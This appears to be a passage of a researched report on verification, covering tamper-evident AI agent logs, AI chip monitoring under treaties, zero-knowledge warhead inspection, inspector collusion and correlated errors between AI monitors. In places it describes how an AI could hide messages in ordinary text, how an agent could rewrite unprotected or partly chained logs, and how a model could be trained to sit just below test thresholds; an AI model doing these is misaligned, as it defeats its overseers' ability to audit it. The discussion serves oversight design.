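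When a choice can't be removed, the host can randomise it. Holding each message for a random number of seconds would disrupt a code based on the time of sending. Measurements are harder to randomise, because changing a digit after the instrument has signed it would invalidate the signature. The station could round its readings before signing them, but seismologists may need the fine detail to identify a small explosion. Anderson puts a seismic station's output at about 100 million bits a day, so if even one bit in a million could be chosen freely, the output could carry 100 hidden bits a day.

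Text can vary in far more ways than a seismic reading, so one AI system could in principle hide a message to another in the wording of an ordinary-looking paragraph.

### Logs that an AI agent can't rewrite

Like a seismometer placed in the country it monitors, an AI agent's log may sit on a machine that the agent controls. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and storing the log where entries can be added but not changed.

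*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a further protection called hash chaining. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an agent changes entry 40, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41.

An agent that controls the whole file could recalculate every fingerprint from entry 41 onwards. The developer can prevent this by regularly copying the latest fingerprint to a separate machine that the agent can't reach. If the developer does this every 100 entries, the agent can secretly rewrite only the entries added since the last copy. Copying each fingerprint immediately would protect those entries too, but would slow the system down.

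Hash chaining preserves false entries as well as true ones, and it can't recover an event that was never logged. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes making a log impossible to change from keeping it complete when the system is busy. It also cites guidance that software should record each event as it happens instead of reconstructing events at the end of a task.

A developer can require the agent to send every command through a program on another machine. The program records each command before carrying it out, and it should refuse further commands if the log stops working. Otherwise, an agent could block the log and continue unrecorded. However, this means a fault in the log would also stop legitimate work.

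Complete logs also create a privacy problem because they may contain personal data, the agent's reasoning and access credentials, which makes them attractive to thieves. Developers can encrypt sensitive fields and limit who may read them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building an agent's logging and the organisations that use the agent responsible for setting up protection against tampering.

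Only the developer needs to trust the log when it is monitoring its own agent. Once a regulator is checking the developer, both fears that Simmons described apply again. The regulator worries that the developer will rewrite its logs, and the developer worries that the logs will reveal its secrets or that the regulator will invent entries. The developer could send the regulator only a fingerprint of each entry as it is made, and both parties could sign it. The regulator could later ask for particular entries and check them against their fingerprints, without storing the rest. Someone would still have to check that the developer's software recorded everything it should.

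### Monitoring AI chips

A treaty on AI might limit how much computing a state uses to train a model. Its inspectors would then have to trust instruments inside data centres owned by the states and companies they are checking.

Some AI chips already produce signed evidence about their software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at startup, and that a remote customer can verify it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to a similar system for ordinary processors, cautions that such a measurement proves which code was loaded, but not that the code is correct.

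These systems also rely on whoever hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. A bank renting computers from a cloud company may reasonably trust its host, but under a treaty the host is the party under suspicion. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that researchers demonstrated practical physical attacks on such protections in 2025, and that a proper fix requires new hardware.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design closer to the one for the Soviet boreholes. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor, which would monitor everything going in and out. This processor could, for example, count the calculations in a training run and sign the total without revealing the model. If anyone broke into the enclosure, it would erase the signing key and could also permanently disable the chip.

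Petrie and Aarne discuss how engineers might build an enclosure that protects a chip from tampering. The electrical resistance of a fine conducting mesh around the chip would change if someone drilled through it, and inspectors would investigate any chip that stopped sending its "all OK" signal. An enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for checking past work, but guaranteeing that a state will follow the rules in future requires one that disables the chip before an attacker can take control of it.

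Several parts of the design are unproven:

- **Cooling.** An advanced chip can give off 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in.
- **Repairs.** A larger enclosure is easier to install, but it is more likely to need opening. If each chip had a 2% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with 72 chips would have a 77% chance of at least one failure.
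- **Skilled attackers.** Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they don't know how much it would cost per chip.
- **Time.** They wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but estimated that chips with the protection built in would take roughly four to eight years to replace older ones in advanced AI work. Adding it to existing chips would be faster but probably less secure.

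An imperfect enclosure could still be useful, because training a large model takes many chips. If each break-in had an independent 1% chance of leaving visible damage, a state would have about a 37% chance of opening 100 enclosures without leaving any, and about a one in 23,000 chance with 1,000 enclosures. But if the state found a method that never left a trace, it could use it on every chip, and the number of chips would no longer help the inspectors.

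Inspectors could also measure activity outside the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes network taps that record random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips. Taps on the connections between individual chips would show more than taps farther out, but they would be harder to install because those connections are extremely fast and often proprietary. Inspectors could also rerun part of the declared work and compare the results, although the owner would want to keep its code hidden from them.

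*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can't yet verify rules about computing in data centres but could after about five years of serious effort. Its proposals include special verification hardware and a jointly checked data centre that could run such comparisons privately.

Until then, states would need a cruder method. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, predicts that either inspectors would have to monitor chips continuously on site or states would have to switch them off. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that rival states might demand a shutdown even if the monitoring worked, because they did not trust it. Inspectors can check fairly easily that a chip has no power, but its owner loses the use of it.

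All of this applies only to chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has used public sources to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a determined search would find more. But satellites may miss a facility that uses less than 10 megawatts, which is enough to run about 10,000 powerful chips. A state with such a facility would not have to break any seals to evade inspectors, just as Iraq did not have to at its undeclared nuclear sites.

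## Inspecting a secret object with equipment neither side trusts

A host can let inspectors read everything a seismometer records, but not every measurement of a nuclear warhead, because the measurements that best prove a warhead is real also help show how to build one.

Treaties between the United States and Russia avoided this problem by counting missiles and bombers, so they did not cover warheads in storage. If a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each object the host handed over was a real warhead. Otherwise the host could dismantle decoys and keep its weapons. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that no state has tried to verify the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms control agreement.

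The host wants to hide which materials a warhead contains, how much of each it contains, and how they are arranged. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), many people argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids sharing such details, and nuclear states also fear that sharing them would weaken their deterrent.

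*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of decoy. An isotopic hoax has the right shape but the wrong material. For example, a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium, which is more than 90% plutonium-239, with plutonium from power reactors, which is only about 60%. A geometric hoax contains the right material in a form that would not work as a weapon, such as rough slabs.

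### Attributes and templates

Inspectors could check an object for attributes, which are properties that both sides agree a warhead should have. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, by Yan and Glaser, describes a Russian system demonstrated in 2009 that checked for three attributes: the presence of plutonium, a plutonium mass above 2 kg, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1.

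Suppose a warhead contains 4 kg of plutonium. The host could keep 1.9 kg, submit a lump of the remaining 2.1 kg and pass all three tests. Glaser, Barak and Goldston warn in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host who knows the agreed thresholds knows exactly which diversions will go undetected. Raising the threshold to 3.9 kg would prevent this diversion but would nearly reveal the true amount. Testing for more attributes, such as symmetry or the presence of explosives, makes a decoy harder to build but also reveals more to the inspectors.

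The alternative is to compare the object with a template, a set of measurements from a warhead of the same type that inspectors already trust. The template can be quite simple. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that one American system identifies objects from just 16 numbers describing their gamma radiation. In a blind test that Yan and Glaser describe, another system told apart 16 types of weapons and components.

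A template would probably expose the 2.1 kg lump, but it can still accept a decoy that produces the same signal. A system that measures only the neutrons an object emits might accept another neutron source of similar shape and strength. One that images the object with fast neutrons might accept a different material that blocks them equally well.

A match also proves only that two objects are alike. If the reference warhead is a decoy, every identical decoy will pass. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, describe how inspectors might obtain a real reference warhead. They would make an unannounced visit to a missile base, pick a deployed warhead at random, and accompany it under seal to the test site. A state is unlikely to put decoys on missiles it relies on for its defence.

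It might still plant a few decoys. In 2014 a panel at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed a template method and suggested picking several deployed warheads and comparing them with each other, as Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) recount in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*. If half the missiles carried decoys, five random picks would all be decoys only about 3% of the time, and a mix of decoys and real warheads would produce a mismatch. The two sides would then have to guard the reference warhead for as long as inspectors needed it.

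Attribute tests need neither a reference warhead nor a stored template, and inspectors can check the equipment with unclassified material. Yan and Glaser report broad agreement that attribute tests suit a mixture of weapon types, while template tests suit many items of one type and are harder to cheat.

### Information barriers and hidden switches

Both methods measure secrets, so the inspectors can't be allowed to see the raw data. An information barrier processes the data inside a closed device and shows only the result, such as a green light for a pass and a red light for a failure.

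The host fears that the device will store or leak the measurements, and the inspectors fear that it will give a false result. Whoever builds it could add a hidden switch, for example one that turns on the green light whenever someone presses the buttons in a certain order. The inspectors could test the device on a hundred known samples without ever triggering the switch.

Inspectors would learn more by taking the device apart after the inspection, but by then its memory might contain the warhead's secrets, so the host would want to keep the device. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, conclude that almost thirty years of research had not produced a widely accepted information barrier.

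One remedy is for the two sides to design the equipment together. Britain and Norway began developing a barrier this way in 2007 and published its circuit plans and software. Joint design helps both sides find flaws, but it can't prove that the device in the room follows the plans.

Simpler electronics make that easier to check. A modern processor has billions of transistors, far too many to inspect one by one. Kütt and Glaser based their barrier on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose processor has 4,237 transistors, all of which hobbyists have mapped. The chip dates from the 1970s, before the warhead inspection was designed, so it is implausible that anyone hid a switch in it to defeat the inspection.

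The Apple IIe sorted gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compared the totals with a template. It could detect subtle differences between small radioactive sources in two to three minutes. However, it needed newly built circuit boards to connect it to the detector. Both sides would also still have to check its software and make sure that nobody had put a modern chip in an old casing.

Kowitt and colleagues removed the processor and software. Their barrier has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, that are large enough to X-ray or test individually. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal from the detector.

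The device counts neutrons that pass through the object and arrive during two chosen time windows. Slower neutrons arrive later, so each window corresponds to a range of energies. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons in one window but not in the other, so the ratio of the two counts depends on how much uranium-235 is in the beam. A row of lights displays each count. The device can't record the full range of energies, which would reveal much more about the object.

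The two sides can also choose at random among supposedly identical devices, as with the dismantled sensors in the previous section. Kowitt and colleagues recommend a version in which the inspectors supply n copies, the host takes apart all but two, and the two sides use the remaining two interchangeably. The researchers put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies.

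That formula applies when a cheat doctors two devices and needs both to survive. If the host is worried about leaks, a single device that secretly records the measurements may be enough to cause one, and it would survive 20% of the time. Reducing that to 2% would take 100 copies. If the host supplies the devices instead, the inspectors should choose which ones to take home for examination, and they should choose before any device has measured a warhead.

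### A proof that reveals nothing else

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify a warhead without recording the secret. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Their earlier paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets. If the two totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't tell how many marbles came from the bags.

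For warheads, the protocol uses neutrons instead of marbles. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets. When a neutron hits a droplet, it can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles remain, so a second exposure adds to the first. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. The two sides agree that every detector should end with about 1,000 bubbles, as it would if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
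2. The host privately takes a neutron picture of a warhead. Behind a thick part, a detector gains 300 bubbles, and behind a thin part, another gains 600.
3. The host prepares two fresh sets of detectors with the complement of this picture, so the first position in each set starts with 700 bubbles and the second with 400.
4. The host presents the trusted reference warhead, the object to be checked and the two sets, all covered. The inspector tosses a coin to decide which set goes with which object.
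5. The neutron source irradiates each object. If both are real, the first position in each set gains 300 bubbles and the second gains 600.
6. The inspector finds about 1,000 bubbles everywhere, a flat result that shows nothing of the warhead's shape.

The inspector learns nothing even from the random errors in the counts. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so 700 + 300 and 400 + 600 both have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32. The inspector could have generated such numbers without seeing a warhead.

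Suppose the object is a decoy. If the host prepares both sets for the real warhead, the decoy will not give a flat result. The host's best plan is to prepare one set for the real warhead and one for the decoy. This works half the time, when the coin pairs each set with the object it was prepared for. Otherwise, both results show a pattern.

The host must prepare new sets for each round, and the inspector tosses the coin again. A cheating host's chance of passing every round is 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after two and 1/1,024 after ten. The host could instead prepare both sets halfway between the warhead and the decoy, so that each result is only slightly wrong. A single round might not reveal such a small error, but adding up the results of many rounds would make it clearer.

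These odds assume that the inspector notices every mismatch. If random errors hide 10% of them, the host's chance of passing rises to at most 55% per round, or about 1 in 400 over ten rounds. More tests also make a false alarm more likely. At a 1% false alarm rate per measurement, an honest host would fail at least one of the 20 measurements about 18% of the time, so both sides should agree in advance on when to repeat a test.

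Checking several objects at once can save time. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, consider one reference warhead, nine objects and ten preloaded sets. If five of the objects are decoys, they go undetected only if the five sets made for them are matched with exactly those five, a chance of 1 in 252. The host's chance is highest, at 1 in 10, with either one decoy or nine. If the inspector overlooks 10% of mismatches, that chance rises to 19% per round, and the chance of passing five rounds is about 1 in 4,000.

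### When an honest test goes wrong

The protocol protects the host's secrets only when the object and detectors match. A mismatch reveals part of the preloaded picture. This gives the host another reason not to cheat, but an honest mistake can also expose secrets. Marleau and colleagues give the extreme example of a neutron source that never turns on. With the numbers above, the inspector would read 700 and 400, and could subtract each from 1,000 to get the secret picture. Slight misalignments could also leak information gradually over many inspections.

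The Sandia panel suggested mixing the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector would know how many readings were wrong but not where. It was unclear whether even the number of wrong readings could reveal something sensitive. The panel also thought inspectors would want to see the equipment reject a known decoy, which would expose some of the preloaded picture. Philippe and colleagues propose a partial substitute in which inspectors choose some detectors after the test, clear the bubbles in them and expose them again to confirm that they work.

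### What the experiments have shown

Philippe and colleagues tested the bubble method with 5 cm cubes of aluminium and steel. Seven detectors recorded neutrons from one direction, with ten exposures added together to reach about 1,200 bubbles per detector. The matching object gave a flat result. Three of the four decoys were obvious, but the fourth, which had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, produced a difference that would occur by chance 1.3% of the time. An inspector would therefore reject it if they allowed a 5% false alarm rate, but accept it if they allowed only 1%.

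Researchers at MIT have developed two methods that are better at detecting when an object contains the wrong isotope. Vavrek and colleagues shone high-energy X-rays through an object and onto a foil whose thickness only the host knew. Each isotope absorbs and re-emits rays at its own energies, so the signal depended on both the object and the foil. Engel and Danagoulian used neutrons and a secret filter. With either method, inspectors can compare two objects by using the same foil or filter for both, but they can't easily work out what either object contains.

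These methods are not strictly zero-knowledge, because inspectors see a measurement that depends on the warhead. Vavrek and colleagues warn that measurements at several energies might provide enough equations to solve for the unknown thicknesses. They suggest adding plates of warhead material to the object, so that inspectors could calculate only an upper limit on those thicknesses.

Engel and Danagoulian also tested a geometric decoy. From the front, a metal box gave the same signal as the cylinder it imitated, but turning both by 45 or 90 degrees revealed the difference. In a real inspection, inspectors would choose the angle at random on the day, and the host would supply a new filter for each angle.

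| Experiment | Stand-in for the warhead | Decoys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippe and colleagues | Aluminium and steel cubes | Cubes moved, added, removed or replaced | Three clearly detected, one borderline |
| Vavrek and colleagues | Depleted uranium in plastic | Lead replacing half or all of the uranium | Differences of 4.6 to 10.7 standard deviations in about an hour per object |
| Engel and Danagoulian | Molybdenum and tungsten cylinder | Different proportions of metal; a box | All detected, the wrong proportions in about five minutes per object |
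| Kowitt and colleagues | Highly enriched uranium foil | Depleted uranium plate | Difference of 6 standard deviations |

None of these experiments used plutonium or a real warhead, and most of the objects were small and simple. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could detect that lead had replaced uranium in a realistic warhead in 15 to 20 minutes per angle, but that their hardest plutonium case would take about five hours. Engel and Danagoulian's neutrons would not easily penetrate a warhead's explosives, so the host would first have to remove the plutonium core. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested their device on geometric decoys, and they used only data from days when the neutron source was stable.

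It is also hard to say which method is best. Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020), in *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment*, write that researchers have no agreed measures, like fuel economy for cars, for comparing how much barriers leak or how much confidence they add.

### A choice that does not exist yet

The zero-knowledge protocol still works even if the host knows everything about it except the result of the next coin toss. The host can know the neutron energy, the statistical test and the inspector's instructions, and it prepares the detectors itself. But it has to finish preparing them before the toss, so it can't learn the result in time to use it.

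This works only if the host can't change the detectors after the toss. Bubble detectors help because they have no electronics that could receive a late instruction. Marleau and colleagues think the inspector's last-minute choice is also useful with other detectors, because it reduces how much the inspectors have to trust the equipment. The choice doesn't ensure that the reference warhead is authentic, so the inspectors still have to obtain a real one and guard it.

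The inspectors may also find it hard to convince anyone else, because an outsider can't tell whether the two sides secretly agreed on the tosses in advance. Cryptographers often want a proof that convinces only the person who took part, but treaty members usually want other countries to believe the result. They could let another country do the tosses.

### Checking secret AI models

AI inspectors would face a similar conflict between transparency and secrecy. A developer might have to prove that it stayed within a limit on computing, or that it is running the same model a safety institute tested, without revealing the model.

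In *Proving the Negative* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Daley considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check a run's size, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are doing. The answers could also reveal which sites do military work and how quickly the country could expand its computing. Even a series of simple certificates might show how often a laboratory runs experiments.

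Better analysis could make this conflict worse. The same tools that help a monitor detect a forbidden run can extract more secrets from the data, so the host may provide less of it. The monitor then becomes less certain and asks for more access. Daley recommends systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host check what the monitor has kept. This approach is still unproven against a determined state.

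The order of steps in the warhead protocol would also work well for inspecting AI training. A developer could divide a training run into 1,000 segments and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of the model at the start and end of each. The inspectors would choose segments at random only after receiving the fingerprints, so the developer could know everything about the procedure except which segments would be checked. A jointly checked computer would then rerun those segments and show only whether the results matched.

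But that computer would also be an information barrier, with the same problems of hidden switches. An Apple IIe can compare 12 numbers but can't rerun part of a modern training run, so the two sides would have to trust chips with billions of transistors or choose at random among many of them. Reruns can also differ slightly because of rounding, and a cheat might try to hide changes within the permitted difference.

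Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the need for a trusted computer. In principle they can confirm any computation, but Marleau and colleagues noted in 2015 that proving even one fairly simple claim about a secret message could take hours or days. Methods have improved since, but training a large model involves far more computation. Such a proof also covers only the training run the developer declares, just as authenticating one warhead doesn't show whether the host has others.

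Template matching is easier for software in one respect, because two copies of a model are either identical or not, and comparing their fingerprints reveals almost nothing about their contents. Inspectors could pick a server in use at random and check that it runs the approved model, much as they would take a reference warhead from a deployed missile.

Software has no fixed physical signature, unlike a warhead, which needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The host can't change how those materials absorb neutrons. A model is a list of numbers, and changing one of them changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves as before. Inspectors therefore can't tell from a mismatch whether the developer fixed a small fault or added a dangerous ability. Deleting a model also achieves little if a copy exists elsewhere, whereas destroying a real warhead leaves the host with one fewer.

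Inspectors could test what a model can do, but that is closer to checking attributes, and a developer that knew the thresholds could train the model to score just below them. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, points out that an inspector looking for a chemical weapon can check whether a substance is present, while an AI inspector has to judge whether an ability is dangerous. AI also changes so quickly that inspectors would have to keep revising their tests.

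Inspecting an AI system while keeping its details secret is hardest when the system is part of a weapon. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious work, states would have only a limited ability to verify compliance with rules for AI-enabled weapons.

Governments would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, which is a political judgement that instruments can't settle. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven.

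## Keeping the monitor independent of the party it watches

Good instruments, thresholds and schedules achieve little if the monitor doesn't recognise or report violations. An inspector may see a violation and keep quiet in return for a bribe or a favour, or in the hope of more work. An inspector may also believe a false explanation from the host. And a monitor that closely resembles the party it watches, such as another copy of the same AI model, may make the same mistake and so fail to notice it.

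These failures need different remedies. Raising an inspector's pay doesn't keep the inspector from being fooled, and a monitor that can't be bribed may still make the same errors as the party it watches.

### Why a supervisor keeps quiet

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, journal version 1986) gives the standard economic account of collusion. In its model, a principal wants a job done, an agent does it, and a supervisor reports to the principal on the agent's work.

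In one example, a factory owner can count the pieces a worker makes but can't tell good ones from faulty ones. An engineer checks a sample and reports the number of faults. If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, a fixed salary is enough to keep the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. The owner can then pay the worker according to the report.

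Having an engineer monitor the worker stops working once the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Suppose a bad report would cost the worker $200. An engineer on a fixed salary gains nothing by filing it, so any payment of less than $200 leaves both of them better off. The engineer then always reports good work, so the owner gains nothing by employing one.

Tirole expected most of these rewards to be favours, not money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers, so managers learned little from the foremen. People exchange favours more easily when they expect to keep working together, which may explain why organisations use outside consultants and move officials between posts.

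The owner can also tie the engineer's pay to later evidence of quality, such as the number of pieces customers return. This is harder in arms control, where the later evidence might be a nuclear test.

### Outbidding a bribe

A principal who uses rewards to keep a supervisor honest has to offer more for a report than the agent would pay to prevent it. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) shows that such rewards can also encourage supervisors to frame innocent people or to extort money from them by threatening to do so.

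In one example, officials catch 11% of offenders, and the fine is $10,000. A caught offender would pay any bribe below $10,000, and an official with no reward for reporting would accept any bribe above zero. Assuming the official gets 70% of the $10,000 at stake, the bribe is $7,000. Officials can also threaten to frame innocent people, who have a 3.3% chance of being in a position where this would work.

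The table extends the example to officials who receive a reward for each report. If the reward is $5,000, an official won't accept less than that and also takes 70% of the remaining $5,000.

| Officials | A caught offender pays | Average cost to an innocent person | Gain above which an offence pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $10,000 fine | $0 | $1,100 |
| Corrupt, no reward | $7,000 bribe | $231 | $539 |
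| Corrupt, $5,000 reward | $8,500 bribe | $281 | $655 |
| Corrupt, reward above $10,000 | $10,000 fine | $330 | $770 |

Only a reward above $10,000 for reporting offenders ends bribery, but it also makes officials frame innocent people whenever they can, because they now earn more from a false report than any victim would pay to avoid it. Deterrence remains weaker than with honest officials, since obeying the law no longer protects people from punishment.

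Polinsky and Shavell recommend the highest possible fines for bribery and framing. But they advise against punishing officials who extort money by threatening to frame someone and don't do it, because those officials might then frame the person and collect the reward instead.

High rewards for reporting violations are safer when the inspectorate requires each report to include evidence that is hard to fabricate, such as signed sensor readings or a sample that a second laboratory can test. A corrupt inspector can still hide a violation.

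An inspectorate can also make bribery more expensive by ensuring that several inspectors each have enough evidence to expose an offender, who then has to bribe all of them. If there are three inspectors and the offender would pay up to $10,000 in total, a reward of $3,334 each for reporting is enough to outbid the offender, provided the three don't bargain as a group. But a state that expects ruinous sanctions might pay millions, and no inspectorate could offer its staff that much for every report.

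An agent and a supervisor can collude before there is anything to report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to agents who pay the supervisor in advance not to monitor. The supervisor can then truthfully say that they saw no violation, so the principal has to check whether the supervisor looked, by repeating some inspections or planting violations for the supervisor to find.

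### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested several of these remedies together. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

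Gujarat already limited auditors to three consecutive years at the same plant, and the regulator could ban dishonest auditors, but false reporting was still widespread.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
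- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The repeat checks showed that the old system understated pollution. At plants that still chose their own auditors, the auditors reported 7% of readings for airborne particles above the legal limit, while the independent engineers found 59%. Auditors put 73% of their readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

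The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the new one. This suggests that the new system changed how auditors behaved rather than merely attracting more honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Part of the measured effect was due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

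The trial tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. The parts probably also support each other. Without repeat checks, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers.

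The regulator's willingness to punish polluters also mattered, and truthful audits would probably have changed much less without it. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants.

### Who appoints and pays arms inspectors

Arms control treaties usually keep the host from paying inspectors directly, but many let it refuse individuals.

| System | Who chooses the inspectors | Who pays them | Can the inspected party refuse one? |
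|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Yes, by hiring another |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers, at random | A central pool | No |
| IAEA safeguards | The agency | The agency, from members' contributions | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The treaty's organisation | The organisation | Yes, but not once it has notice of an inspection |
| US–Russian nuclear treaties | The other government | The other government | Yes, within limits |

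A state may want a veto over who inspects it because an inspector might be a spy, but a veto also lets the state remove inspectors who are good at their job. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. The agency said they made up about a third of its most experienced inspectors there.

Even a limited right to refuse inspectors can greatly increase a host's chance of getting a lenient one. Suppose three in ten inspectors are lenient and the host knows which ones. A random draw gives it a lenient inspector 30% of the time. If it can refuse two names before accepting the third, its chance rises to 66%. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this problem by requiring states to raise any objections when they receive the general list of inspectors, before they know who will come on a particular visit.

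The inspected party can pay for inspections without controlling the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that has to destroy its weapons normally covers the cost of verification by paying the organisation that employs the inspectors. The UN body that resumed inspections in Iraq in 2002 paid its staff from Iraqi oil revenue that the UN controlled, much as Gujarat's auditors received their fees from a pool.

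That body's predecessor, UNSCOM, relied heavily on experts on loan from governments, which often paid them. The United States used some UNSCOM inspections to gather intelligence for itself, which supported Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies. An inspectorate therefore needs to be independent of the governments that support it as well as of the country it inspects.

American and Russian arms inspectors work openly for a rival of the country they inspect. This makes them unlikely to collude with their host, but their own government may exaggerate a violation or prefer to overlook one, as the Allies did with Germany in the 1920s. Evidence that both sides can authenticate makes exaggeration harder, but it can't force a government to act on a violation.

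### Two monitors that make the same mistakes

As with the sensors that listen for nuclear tests, a second monitor helps only if it catches violations that the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AI models accept the same false claim. It works equally well for two monitors that miss the same violation. If they miss shares p and q of all violations and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

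share both miss = pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

If each monitor misses 10%, this is 1% plus 9% multiplied by the correlation.

| Correlation between errors | Violations both miss | Chance the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 (they fail alike) | 10% | 100% |

If the two monitors' errors are independent, adding the second reduces undetected violations by 90%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it reduces them by slightly less than half, and if both monitors miss the same violations, it doesn't reduce them at all.

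Different AI models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models that shared a developer or basic design, and between more accurate models, even those from different developers.

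*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors became more alike as the models grew more capable. Better models make fewer errors, so two of them may still miss less together than two weaker models would. But as models improve, adding another monitor provides a smaller share of the benefit that an independent one would.

Using a large panel of judges doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth: n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never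 raise the total above 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality should be right nearly 100% of the time when they agree. People often disagree about the sentences used, so the models may do better on clearer cases. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between four and six votes.

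### Choosing an AI model to watch another

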